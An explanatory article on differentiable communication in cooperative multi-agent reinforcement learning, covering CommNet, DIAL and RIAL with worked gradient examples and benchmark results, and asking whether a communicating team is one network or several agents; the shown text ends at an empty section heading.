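# Differentiable communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and when a team becomes a single network

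## Agents, messages and gradients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs into one environment. Often each has only part of the relevant information, so researchers let them send each other messages. Since 2016, many designs have used vectors of real numbers as messages, and training passes the receiver's errors back through those vectors to adjust the sender. Ordinary neural networks learn by passing errors back from layer to layer in the same way, so critics have asked whether such a team consists of several agents or is one large network whose parts are merely called agents.

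### Acting on part of the picture

An agent here is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, and each agent has its own observations and actions. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation and acts, and the environment returns a reward rₜ. Training aims for a high return, the sum rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

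In an invented example, two cars, A and B, approach a junction along streets that a building hides from each other. Each car is either near the junction or far from it, with even odds and independently of the other. Each can go or wait. If both are near and both go, they collide and the team loses ten points. The team also loses one point each time a car waits, and nothing else affects the score. Both cars receive the team's total as their reward, which is called a shared reward.

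Without a radio, the pair's best strategy is for A always to go and for B to wait whenever B is near. They never collide, but B waits half the time, so the average penalty is 0.5. Half of those waits are unnecessary because A is far away. If B knew A's position, it would wait only when both cars were near, one time in four, and the average penalty would fall to 0.25. A one-bit message telling B whether A is near is enough to achieve this. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019) make the general point in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a common reward gives agents a reason to cooperate, while partial observation gives them a reason to communicate.

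The standard model of one agent in this position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o. Three functions connect them:

- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward
- O(o | a, s′), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′

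The state at the junction contains both cars' positions, but B observes only its own. Since a single observation may not determine the state, a policy in a POMDP maps the whole history of observations to an action.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to teams. Their decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has n agents, and the three functions become P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) and O(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ, s′). There is still one state and one reward, but there are now n observations and n actions. With n = 1 the model is a POMDP again. A solution is a joint policy, which is a list of local policies, one per agent, each of which maps that agent's own history hᵢ to its own action aᵢ. (Bernstein and colleagues also proved that finding the best joint policy is, in the worst case, far harder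 than solving a POMDP.)

For policies that choose at random, Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the joint policy as a product:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Each factor contains only one agent's history, whereas a centralised controller maps all the histories together to all the actions together. In the junction example, each car has two possible observations and two actions, so it has four local policies, and the pair has 4 × 4 = 16 joint policies. A single controller that receives both observations faces four situations and can choose among four pairs of actions in each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 policies. The rule "A goes, and B waits only if both are near" is one of these 256 policies but not one of the 16, because it makes B's action depend on A's observation.

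As Amato points out, one can include messages in the same model by adding them to the sets of actions and observations, so that a message is an action for its sender and an observation for its receiver.

### How an error crosses from one car to the other

Most policies in this field are neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations such as multiplication and addition. A computation graph shows every number in the calculation as a node, with an arrow from each operation's inputs to its output. Training requires a loss, which is a single number at the end of the graph that measures error, and the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight, or adjustable number, in the network.

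Backpropagation finds those derivatives in two phases, which *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes as a case of a more general technique. The program first runs the calculation forwards and stores each intermediate value. It then works backwards from the loss. To find a node's derivative, it takes each later node that the node feeds, multiplies the later node's derivative by the local slope between the two, and adds up the products. This is the chain rule of calculus applied to a graph. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights, however many there are, and the program then moves each weight a small step against its derivative.

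In reinforcement learning, the loss has to come from rewards. One common method, deep Q-learning, trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the return expected after taking it. The loss is the squared difference between that estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Now give A a transmitter. Let x be 2 when A is near and 0 when it is far. A's network has a single weight w and sends the real number m = wx. B's network has a single weight v and brakes with force y = vm. Suppose that A is near and that the right braking force is 1, so the loss is L = (y − 1)². (A fixed target stands in here for one derived from rewards.) With w = 0.5 and v = 3, the message is 1, the braking force is 3 and the loss is 4. Going backwards:

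- the derivative of L with respect to y is 2(y − 1) = 4
- with respect to the message m it is 4 × v = 12
- with respect to A's weight w it is 12 × x = 24

A step of size 0.01 changes w from 0.5 to 0.26. The derivative for B's own weight is 4 × m = 4, so the same step size changes that weight from 3 to 2.96. When the cars repeat the approach, B brakes with a force of about 1.54 and the loss is about 0.29.

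The 12 and the 24 are cross-agent gradients, which are derivatives of one agent's loss with respect to another agent's message or weights. B braked too hard, but A received most of the correction. Nothing in the arithmetic marks where the number passed from one car to the other. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that their real-valued messages "function as any other network activation".

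Even with continuous messages, a channel is differentiable only if the training program holds both halves of the computation graph. If another manufacturer built B and kept its network private, A could send the same numbers but would not receive the gradient of 12.

### Why a sampled symbol breaks the chain

Suppose A has a horn instead of a transmitter. It can now send only two symbols, a honk or silence, and its network sets only the probability θ of a honk. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 almost never changes what A does. The frequency of honks changes smoothly with θ, but each symbol is either a honk or silence, so it has no useful slope with respect to θ for the chain rule to multiply by. A fixed threshold ("honk if the output is above zero") has the same problem, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

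*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) divides the nodes of a graph into deterministic nodes, which are functions of their inputs, and stochastic nodes, which are random draws whose probabilities depend on their inputs. The symbol is a stochastic node, so derivatives from the loss stop there.

The expected loss still varies smoothly with θ, and this offers a way round. Write f(x) for the loss that follows symbol x, and p(x; θ) for the probability of that symbol. The expected loss is the sum of p(x; θ)f(x) over the symbols. Only p depends on θ, and the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p. Substituting gives

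∂/∂θ E[f(x)] = E[ f(x) · ∂/∂θ log p(x; θ) ]

The right-hand side is an average over samples, so one can estimate it by letting A honk or stay silent many times and recording the value of f each time. This is the score-function estimator, called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. It doesn't use the derivative of f, so no gradient has to pass through the channel or B.

The drawback of this estimator is noise, as the horn example shows. Suppose both cars are near, A is going, and B waits only if it hears a honk, so that a honk leads to a cost of 1 and silence to a cost of 10. At θ = 0.5 the true slope is 1 − 10 = −9, so more honking lowers the expected cost. A single trial gives either 1 × 2 = 2 after a honk, which taken alone would make honking rarer, or 10 × (−2) = −20 after silence. Only the average of the two is −9. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the cost, which leaves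 the average unchanged. With the expected cost of 5.5 as the baseline, both outcomes in this example give exactly −9. In real problems, a baseline usually doesn't remove all the noise. Schulman and colleagues note that the estimator tends to have higher variance than differentiation along the path, where both are possible, and that its variance often grows with the number of sampled dimensions.

A message can include randomness and still be differentiable, as long as it is a smooth function of the weights once the random part has been drawn. If A transmits a real number with noise added, m = wx + noise, the program can hold the noise fixed and differentiate m with respect to w as before. Some designers keep discrete symbols but substitute a smooth approximation during training. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, mention one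 such method, the Gumbel-softmax trick, and point out that its gradients are biased.

Even with a differentiable channel, the cars learn partly by trial and error. A's decision to drive on affects B through the street, and the training program normally has no equations for what happens there, so the cars have to learn about these effects from rewards.

### Common weights and common training

Agents that use such channels often share parameters too, though parameter sharing does not require a channel. In parameter sharing, all agents use copies of the same network weights. They can still behave differently because they receive different observations and build up different histories, and designers often add each agent's index number as an input so that the copies can specialise. According to Foerster and colleagues, sharing makes learning faster because one network has far fewer parameters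 to learn than several.

In centralised training with decentralised execution, a training program has access to all the agents, usually in a simulator. Afterwards, each agent runs on its own observations and any messages it receives. The training program can use information that the agents won't have later, including each other's weights and histories and the true state of the environment. Amato says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea. He interprets it broadly, as any information or coordination that is available during learning but not during execution. Parameter sharing qualifies under that interpretation, and so does a cross-agent gradient, because agents need it only while they learn.

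### Three senses of "one model"

People may call a communicating team a single model because of how it runs, how it learned or what it is for. A team can be one model in one of these respects and several in another. The arguments over differentiable communication depend on which respect is meant.

A running team always has a joint controller, a function from all the agents' observations to all their actions. Even two cars without a radio have one, since their local policies can be listed side by side and called a function. The description is more informative when it specifies the function's form, in particular whether each agent's action can depend on every agent's observation, as it can for Amato's centralised controller. Messages let an agent's action depend on other agents' observations, as far as their capacity allows. One bit is enough at the junction, where A has only one bit to tell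 B, but it would not be enough if B needed A's camera image. The usual example of a team that can be drawn as one network is Sukhbaatar and colleagues' CommNet (2016), in which each agent's layers receive the average of the other agents' internal vectors.

A team can be called a single network if it trains with one gradient computation. All the agents' weights then sit in one computation graph, and a backward pass from one agent's loss runs through a message into another agent's network. DIAL works this way, and Foerster and colleagues call it "end-to-end trainable across agents". The property describes how the weights were trained, so it would still hold if two cars learned through such a channel and then drove for years with a cruder one. Agents that learned to signal by REINFORCE lack the property, though they may exchange messages at every step, because no derivative ever crossed between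 them. With parameter sharing, agent B's loss does change the weights that agent A will use, but it does so through B's own copy of the network and doesn't require a message.

One condition is that all the agents share an objective. In a Dec-POMDP, a single reward function R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) scores the whole team. The two cars without a radio already met this condition, and they would have met it however far apart they learned. If each car were penalized only for its own waits, the condition would fail, even if the connections and weights stayed the same.

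A traffic computer that steered two cars and learned from their shared score would be one model in all three respects, with a single function, a common gradient and a common objective. Two rival taxis that broadcast all their sensor data could also come close to computing a single function while driving, but if each company trained its own taxi on its own fares, they would share neither a gradient nor an objective.

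## The view that a team with a differentiable channel is one network

In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) presented CommNet, one of the field's founding systems, and described its team of agents as a single network. CommNet is designed for teams with a shared reward. They wrote that in this case there is "no difference between each agent having its own controller" and viewing the agents as pieces of a larger model. They took the second view and described CommNet as a large feedforward network, meaning that numbers flow from input to output without loops. The network takes in all the agents' observations and outputs all their actions, and each agent occupies some of its units.

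### How CommNet works

CommNet takes each agent j from observation to action in four steps:

1. An encoder r turns the agent's observation sⱼ into a vector hⱼ, the agent's hidden state.
2. A module f computes a new hidden state from the old one and an incoming message cⱼ, so that hⱼ′ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ). At the first update the message is normally zero.
3. The channel sets the next cⱼ to the mean of the other agents' new hidden states.
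4. After K rounds of updating and averaging, a decoder q turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

All the agents use the same encoder, module f and decoder. They broadcast their hidden states, so no separate part composes a message. The weights inside f determine what a receiver takes from the average of these states.

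In this version, all the exchanges happen before any agent acts. In another, the agents communicate once per time step and carry their hidden states forward, which makes the team a recurrent network, one that feeds its state at each step into its calculation at the next. There is also a local version, in which each agent averages only over the agents within range.

The larger model is easiest to see when f is a single linear layer followed by a nonlinearity σ, a fixed function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The update is then hⱼ′ = σ(Hhⱼ + Ccⱼ), where the matrix H holds the weights for the agent's own state and C holds the weights for the message. If the hidden states of all J agents stand end to end in one long vector h, the update for the whole team is h′ = σ(Th). For three agents, T is

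```
H     C/2   C/2
C/2   H     C/2
C/2   C/2   H
```

The formula σ(Th) also describes an ordinary layer of a feedforward network. CommNet's layer differs only in the pattern of its weights, with H along the diagonal and C/(J − 1) everywhere else.

For example, suppose the three agents have one-number hidden states h = (1, 2, 3), with H = 1, C = 1 and no nonlinearity. Agent 1 receives the mean of 2 and 3, which is 2.5, and adds it to its own 1 to get 3.5. The other two agents similarly get 4 and 4.5. Multiplying h by the matrix gives the same results. The matrix's first row is (1, ½, ½), so the first result is 1 × 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5.

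Suppose agent 1 should have reached 3, so that its loss is ½(h₁′ − 3)². Its error is 0.5, which is also the derivative of the loss with respect to h₁′. Agent 2's hidden state feeds h₁′ through a weight of ½, so it receives a gradient of 0.25, although agent 2's output doesn't appear in the loss. Agent 3 also receives 0.25.

These gradients continue into the encoders. Suppose the shared encoder multiplies each observation by a weight r = 1, and the observations are 1, 2 and 3. The derivative of agent 1's loss with respect to r is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. Of this, 0.5 comes from agent 1's own use of the encoder and 1.25 comes from the messages.

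The team can also grow without new parameters. If a fourth agent with a hidden state of 4 joins, the weights off the diagonal become ⅓, and agent 1 computes 1 + (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 4. Sukhbaatar and colleagues wanted this flexibility for tasks such as communication between moving cars, where agents join and leave.

When reward is the only training signal, a CommNet team learns its actions by trial and error and its messages by backpropagation, which the junction example treated separately. The agents sample their actions and learn which ones earn reward through the score-function estimator. The probability of agent 1's action depends on the messages it received, so the derivative of that probability passes back through the channel into the other agents' encoders, as the 0.25 did.

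### The argument from the discrete bottleneck

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, similarly conclude that continuous communication turns a multi-agent system into a single large network, based on the channel alone. They argue that a continuous vector connecting two agents' networks is equivalent to another layer of activations in a larger network that contains both. Training errors can pass back through the vector, and it effectively gives each agent access to the other's internal states. Their example is DIAL, the other founding design of 2016.

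In their account, discrete symbols remove both connections. The receiver can't send detailed error information back to the sender, so each agent learns only from the reward. Like a person, it has to treat the others as part of its environment, with no access to their internal states. They therefore hold that the discrete bottleneck is what makes a simulation "genuinely 'multi-agent'".

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also speak of one model, but they do so because the agents share a reward, which would apply whatever channel the agents used. In their experiments, they treat agents that send symbols, and even agents that send nothing, as other forms of the same controller. Lazaridou and Baroni also introduce their argument with agents that share a reward, but unlike Sukhbaatar and colleagues, they count such a team as several agents if it communicates in symbols.

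The gradient of 0.25 in the example shows that the argument about the extra layer is correct as an account of learning. But whether messages are continuous or discrete doesn't always determine whether a team shares a gradient. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) points out that training with the Gumbel-softmax trick in effect uses continuous communication, even if the agents exchange symbols afterwards. Conversely, cars whose manufacturers keep their networks private can exchange real numbers without sharing a gradient.

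How much agents can access of each other's internal states depends on the design and the size of the team. In CommNet the message is the hidden state, so in a team of two each agent receives the other's full hidden state at that layer, while in a team of ten it receives only the average of the other nine. In other designs the sender's weights compute a separate output for the message, and the receiver gets only that output.

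A discrete step also doesn't always create a second agent. An image classifier that sampled a symbol halfway through its layers would still be one classifier, because there would be no second set of observations and actions after the symbol.

### Sentences as agents

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also applied CommNet to bAbI, a set of 20 toy tasks that have no agents in the usual sense. In each task, a program reads a short story and answers a question about it. The researchers assigned an "agent" to each sentence of the story and broadcast the question to all of them as the first message. After two communication steps, the model added up the final hidden states and decoded the sum into a single word. The researchers trained it on the correct answers, without rewards.

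The mean error was 7.1%, against 15.2% for a version without communication. The gain varied widely by task. The error fell from 69.0% to 3.2% on one task, but only from 69.5% to 68.3% on another. MemN2N, an earlier network designed for reasoning over stories, had a mean error of 4.2%.

If an agent is a policy with its own observations and actions, these sentences are not agents, because none of them acts. The model is a text-reading network whose units are grouped by sentence. The same equations describe both this network and the one that coordinates cars, so whether a group of units is an agent depends on whether it has its own actions, not on the equations.

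Programmers have met this question when using RLlib, a software library for reinforcement learning that keeps agents' policies separate. On its forum, a user called kia asked why this separation conflicted with differentiable communication. The reply was that one policy's training could use the other agents' observations, actions and rewards, but only as fixed data, so RLlib couldn't then compute gradients through another agent's model. In *Communication in MARL*, on the same forum, Ofir_Abu asked how to build DIAL, and another user suggested creating a single agent that controls all the agents. This suggestion reflects the limits of one library at the time, but it also shows that a programmer can take the single-network description literally.

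### What CommNet gives up as a joint controller

A CommNet is a joint controller in which the agents have identical weights, each agent receives only an average, and the agents draw their actions separately. Most joint controllers do not have all of these restrictions.

With ten agents and 50 units each, an unrestricted matrix T has 500 × 500 = 250,000 weights, while CommNet's T repeats two 50 × 50 matrices and so has only 5,000 distinct weights. A layer is permutation-equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved that a layer with one number per input has this property exactly when all its diagonal weights are equal and all its other weights are equal. They cite CommNet's architecture as a special case. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) gives the form for vectors,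 which is a linear function of each element's own vector plus a linear function of the sum of the others. So a linear CommNet layer, apart from its fixed scaling, has the most general form that a permutation-equivariant linear layer can have.

The drawback is that CommNet cannot distinguish between identical agents. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) proved in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, in a family of designs that includes CommNet, agents with the same observation and an equivalent place in the communication graph always get the same output. If two such agents have to take opposite actions, no setting of the weights can determine which agent takes which action. When agents communicate only with their neighbours, whole teams can also be indistinguishable. For example, six agents in a ring and six agents in two separate triangles all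 have two neighbours, so if every agent has the same observation, they compute the same output in both arrangements.

Morris and colleagues proved that adding a unique identity number or random noise to each observation removes the limit. They tested this with four simulated drones that started with the same view and had to spread out to find a target. When the drones always took their most probable action, CommNet needed 13.8 steps on average without identity numbers and 9.6 with them. The original CommNet experiments with levers, cars and combat all included identities in the observations, so the limit didn't apply to them.

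Agents can make up for averaging, which looks like a more serious loss, by broadcasting more numbers. In the worked example, agent 1 receives 2.5 whether the others hold 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If each agent also broadcasts the square of its number, the average square is 6.5 in the first case and 8.5 in the second, so agent 1 can tell them apart. Segol and Lipman (2019), in *On Universal Equivariant Set Networks*, used sums of powers like these to prove that networks built from layers like CommNet's can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function on a bounded range of inputs, provided that the layers are wide enough. A single averaging layer is enough, but the result fails with none, because an agent that receives nothing from the others can't report the sum of everyone's inputs.

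The required width could be a problem in practice. Segol and Lipman's formula gives a width that is always sufficient, though a smaller one may be enough. For ten agents that each observe one number and output one number, the formula gives 13 units per agent. If each agent observes 50 numbers instead, it gives more than 75 billion.

Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* that trained agents can work around averaging with far fewer units. In their game, each agent receives one of two labels and must state how many of the others have the same one. They compared CommNet's averaging with attention, which computes a separate weight for each incoming message. With three agents and 24 possible labels, the averaging team earned 0.993 of the maximum reward, the attention team 0.847, and agents without a channel 0.379.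 When the researchers examined the messages in a smaller version with eight labels, they found that the agents used only two of the four numbers available in each message. One number grew roughly exponentially along the list of labels and the other roughly logarithmically, so nearly every pair of messages had a distinct average.

This code supports the single-network view of learning, because the senders' weights had adapted to an operation that the channel performs on messages after they are sent. But with three labels and 24 agents, the averaging team's reward fell to 0.381, and the reward with attention was 0.363. Larger teams also had more possible answers, so averaging may not be the only cause of the drop.

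Agents still draw their actions separately even when every agent knows everything. In CommNet, messages let each agent's action probabilities depend on all the observations, but the joint probability is still a product with one factor per agent. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows the consequence in the XOR game, where two agents succeed if they choose different actions. A single controller can flip one coin to decide which agent takes which action. If each agent flips its own coin, they fail half the time. They can succeed every time only if they settle on different fixed actions, which earns the full reward but always produces the same pair of actions.

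Agents that can't settle on fixed roles lose reward as well. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) considers tasks in which exactly K agents must act and each agent acts with the same probability. If ten agents each act with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly one acts is only 39%, and no other shared probability gives a higher chance. Identity numbers can solve this too, since the agents can agree that the one with the lowest number acts. The agents can also use noise in their observations as a shared source of randomness if they exchange it before they choose.

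### The single network that did worse

The simplest test of CommNet by Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2016) was a game with five levers and a pool of 500 agents. In each round, five agents drawn at random each pulled a lever simultaneously, and the reward was proportional to the number of different levers pulled. Each agent saw only its own identity number. Trained with reinforcement learning, CommNet's agents pulled 94% of the levers on average, against 59% for agents without communication. That baseline is weak, because five agents choosing at random would pull about 67% of the levers on average (1 − 0.8⁵), so the benefit of communication is better measured from 67%.

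The main comparison used two richer tasks. In the traffic junction, up to ten cars crossed a grid, each car saw only the cells around it, and a run counted as a failure if any cars collided. In combat, five agents fought five programmed opponents that shared their vision. The researchers compared CommNet with three other controllers:

- an independent controller, in which the agents use the same weights but exchange nothing
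- a fully connected network, which takes in all the agents' encoded observations, puts out all their actions and may use any matrix T
- a discrete version, in which agents broadcast sampled symbols and learn to do so by reinforcement

They built three versions of each controller, using plain feedforward layers (MLP), a simple recurrent network (RNN) or an LSTM, a recurrent network that can retain information for longer. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs, in per cent.

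| Controller | Junction failures, MLP | Junction failures, RNN | Junction failures, LSTM | Combat wins, MLP | Combat wins, RNN | Combat wins, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 34.2 ± 1.3 | 37.3 ± 4.6 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
| Fully connected | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 17.7 ± 7.1 | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 19.6 ± 4.2 |
| Discrete messages | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 29.1 ± 6.7 | 33.4 ± 9.4 | 46.4 ± 0.7 |
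| CommNet | 2.2 ± 0.6 | 7.6 ± 1.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 | 44.5 ± 13.4 | 44.4 ± 11.9 | 49.5 ± 12.6 |

CommNet had the best average in every column. Its lead at the junction is clear, but its combat results varied so much between runs that its advantage over the independent controller there is uncertain. On a harder map with four connected junctions, CommNet failed in 22.5% of runs and the independent controller in 26.9%, a small gap when each figure has a standard deviation of about 6 points.

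The results for the fully connected model, an unrestricted single network, matter most for the single-network view. In combat the model did far worse than CommNet and worse than agents that couldn't communicate. At the junction it beat the independent controller with two of the three module types and lost to it with the RNN. If a team with a differentiable channel is simply one network, one might expect an unrestricted network to do at least as well as CommNet.

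The fully connected network probably did worse because it was harder to train. For a fixed list of agents, it could compute whatever CommNet computes, since its matrix T can take any values, including CommNet's. But it had many more weights, and what it learned for an agent in one position didn't carry over to the others. Five fighters can occupy five positions in 120 orders, each of which is a different input to a fully connected network, although all of them are equivalent in CommNet. The comparison covers only one training recipe and five runs per entry, so it doesn't show that a better-tuned single network would also have failed.

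Zaheer and colleagues found the same pattern without any agents. Their network had to pick out the odd face in a set of 16 images and succeeded on 75% of the test sets. When they replaced its permutation-equivariant layers with fully connected layers of the same size, accuracy dropped to about 6.3%, the rate of random guessing. Accuracy was just as low on the training sets, so the fully connected version had not learned the task. As with the sentences in bAbI, dividing the network into identical parts helped even though no part acts. CommNet's advantage is therefore stronger evidence that this division helps a network learn than that the parts are agents.

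The discrete team's poor results may not be due to discrete messages alone, because the team was also trained differently from CommNet. Its senders learned from noisy rewards, while CommNet's received gradients. *Emergent Quantized Communication* later reported that agents performed almost as well with messages in a binary alphabet as with continuous ones when they used quantization, which rounds message values to a limited set. The tasks were different, but the result suggests that discrete symbols in themselves need not hurt a team's performance much. Lazaridou and Baroni had earlier found that continuous channels systematically improved coordination, while discrete channels brought no consistent gains as environments grew more complex.

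Later designs outperformed CommNet on harder tasks. When Morris and colleagues compared six designs in 2022, CommNet solved every test episode of an easy traffic junction. On a medium one it succeeded in 76% of episodes, with wide variation between runs. IC3Net, which adds a gate that controls when agents communicate, reached 97%, and DGN, in which agents exchange information over a graph set by the environment, reached 100%. More elaborate designs didn't always do better, and TarMAC, which uses attention, reached only 6%. All six belong to the family that Morris and colleagues analysed, in which agents with shared weights pass messages over a graph. The stronger designs improved on CommNet by changing which agents receive messages from which others and when, and they kept the division into repeated parts that the fully connected network lacked.

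## The view that agents stay separate when they run apart

Lazaridou and Baroni use DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) as their example of agents that merge into one network. But DIAL's agents exchange real numbers only during training, and afterwards they exchange only bits. Foerster and colleagues, who introduced DIAL, regard the connections between the networks as a means of training. They use a form of centralised training with decentralised execution, which they describe as also standard in multi-agent planning.

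On this view, agents are separate if each one chooses its actions from its own observations, its own memory and the messages it receives, regardless of how it got its weights. Designers still describe their systems this way. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, use the team's reward during training but stress that a trained agent needs only its local observation and incoming messages.

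DIAL fits this view better than CommNet. A DIAL message sent at one time step arrives at the next, so an agent can always act on the information it already has. In the version of CommNet that averages several times before each action, no agent can act until the others have finished computing. CommNet's agents also broadcast their hidden states, whereas a DIAL agent may send a single bit.

### How DIAL trains a one-bit message

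Each DIAL agent is a recurrent network called a C-Net. At each time step it takes in the agent's observation, the messages that others sent at the previous step, the agent's last action and its index number. It has two outputs. One is a Q-value for each possible action, from which the agent normally picks the highest. The other is the message m, a real number or a vector of them, which goes to a component called the discretise/regularise unit, or DRU. The DRU has two modes:

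- in training, DRU(m) = logistic(m + noise), where the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1
- in use, DRU(m) = 1 if m is above zero, and 0 otherwise

Suppose m = 0.5. In use, the receiver gets a 1. In training without noise, it would get 0.62 and might learn to treat that differently from 0.9, even though both become 1 in use. With σ = 2, a noise value of +2 turns the message into 0.92 and −2 turns it into 0.18, so the receiver can't rely on the message. If m = 6, the same noise values give 0.9997 and 0.98. A sender can therefore get a signal through reliably only with large positive or negative values of m. These reach the receiver as numbers close to 1 or 0, which the threshold changes very little.

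During training, the program runs a whole episode forwards and then works backwards from the last step. For each message it calculates μ, the derivative of the team's later errors with respect to that message. With two agents,

μₜ = ∂(receiver's squared error at t + 1)/∂m̂ₜ + μₜ₊₁ × ∂m̂ₜ₊₁/∂m̂ₜ

where m̂ is the message after the DRU. The first term covers the message's effect on the receiver's next Q-value. The second covers its effect on what the receiver sends in turn, so a message can get credit for a reward that arrives many steps later. The program then multiplies μₜ by the slope of the DRU and by the derivative of m with respect to each of the sender's weights. In the earlier example of the two cars, μ corresponds to the gradient of 12 that reached the message, and the final product to the 24 that reached A's weight.

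### The same game without a gradient between agents

For comparison, Foerster and colleagues built reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), which treats sending a message as a second kind of action. The network estimates a Q-value for each possible message, and training adjusts these estimates using the reward. No gradient passes from one agent to another. If the agents also have separate weights, each learns separately from its own experience, just as it later runs separately.

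RIAL's senders get less information from each trial than DIAL's. RIAL's error concerns only the message the agent sent, while DIAL's gradient has a component for every number in the message. RIAL also needs one output for each possible message, so 256 possible messages require 256 outputs, while DIAL needs only eight, one per bit.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how RIAL can get stuck. Agents 1 and 2 each observe a random bit, s₁ and s₂. Agent 1 sends a one-bit message, and agent 2 then chooses an action a₂, which is 0 or 1 here. The reward is

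r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

which is +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Agent 2 can always win if it knows s₁, and without that knowledge it wins half the time.

If agent 2 still chooses at random, the reward is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, whatever agent 1 observes and sends. Agent 1's Q-values for both messages are zero and its average error is zero, so its training favors neither message.

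Under DIAL, the sender learns from the receiver's error instead. Let the receiver's estimate be Q = 0.1 × (−1)^(s₂ + a₂) × m, a faint response to the message of the kind that random starting weights might produce. (For simplicity, m here goes to the receiver without passing through the DRU.) If m is currently 0 and s₁ is 0, the four cases are:

| s₂ | a₂ | Reward r | Receiver's error, Q − r | Slope of Q with respect to m | Error × slope |
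|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The rewards cancel, but the products in the last column don't, because the slope changes sign whenever the error does. Training moves m against its gradient, so m rises. When s₁ is 1, all the rewards change sign, the products become +0.1, and training lowers m. So the sender starts to send different numbers for its two observations, and the receiver can learn to use the difference.

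This only works if the receiver already responds a little to the message, and if that response differs between rows. A slope of zero in every row would make all the products zero, and a slope of +0.1 in every row would make them cancel, as the rewards do. The example also shows RIAL when it is weakest, before agent 2 acts on the messages. Once agent 2 does, agent 1's reward depends on what it sends, and RIAL can learn too.

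### Prisoners and digits

Foerster and colleagues first tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and puts him in a room with a light switch. The prisoner can leave the switch on or off, and he can announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. The warden frees them all if the announcement is true and executes them all if it is false. In the game, a true announcement earns 1, a false one earns −1, and making none before time runs out earns 0. The switch is a one-bit message that only the prisoner in the room can see. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, Foerster and colleagues count 4³⁵⁴²⁸⁸ possible joint policies.

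RIAL and DIAL were each trained with and without parameter sharing. With three prisoners and a limit of six days, all four versions found an optimal policy within 5,000 training episodes and clearly beat agents that could not communicate. DIAL with shared parameters learned much faster than RIAL, and sharing sped up both methods.

The four versions differed more with four prisoners. DIAL with shared weights did best, while RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. DIAL with separate weights did about as well as RIAL with shared weights. The cross-agent gradient therefore helped, but sharing weights seems to have helped about as much.

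The other two tasks used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, two agents each see a red or green digit, send one bit and then choose one of two actions. Part of the reward depends on whether the partner's digit is odd or even (its parity), and another part, worth half as much, depends on its colour. Each agent can earn 2 on average if the bit encodes parity, but only 1 if it encodes colour. The reward has the same kind of cancelling signs as the appendix example.

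DIAL clearly did best, but it reached the optimal code only with shared weights. RIAL fluctuated around poor solutions. A code for colour is probably one solution where the agents get stuck, because a sender that switches to parity gains nothing until the receiver switches too.

In the multi-step game, each agent has to name the other's digit at the fifth time step, after receiving four one-bit messages, and gets no reward before then. Four bits are just enough to distinguish ten digits. RIAL failed to learn this task, while DIAL with shared weights reached optimal performance. DIAL handles the delayed reward well because a chain of gradients connects the first bit to the final guess.

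These results support joint training. Agents trained together can run apart, with one bit per message, and they often learned better than agents kept apart from the start. But the results don't settle whether the finished agents are separate.

### How noise narrows the channel

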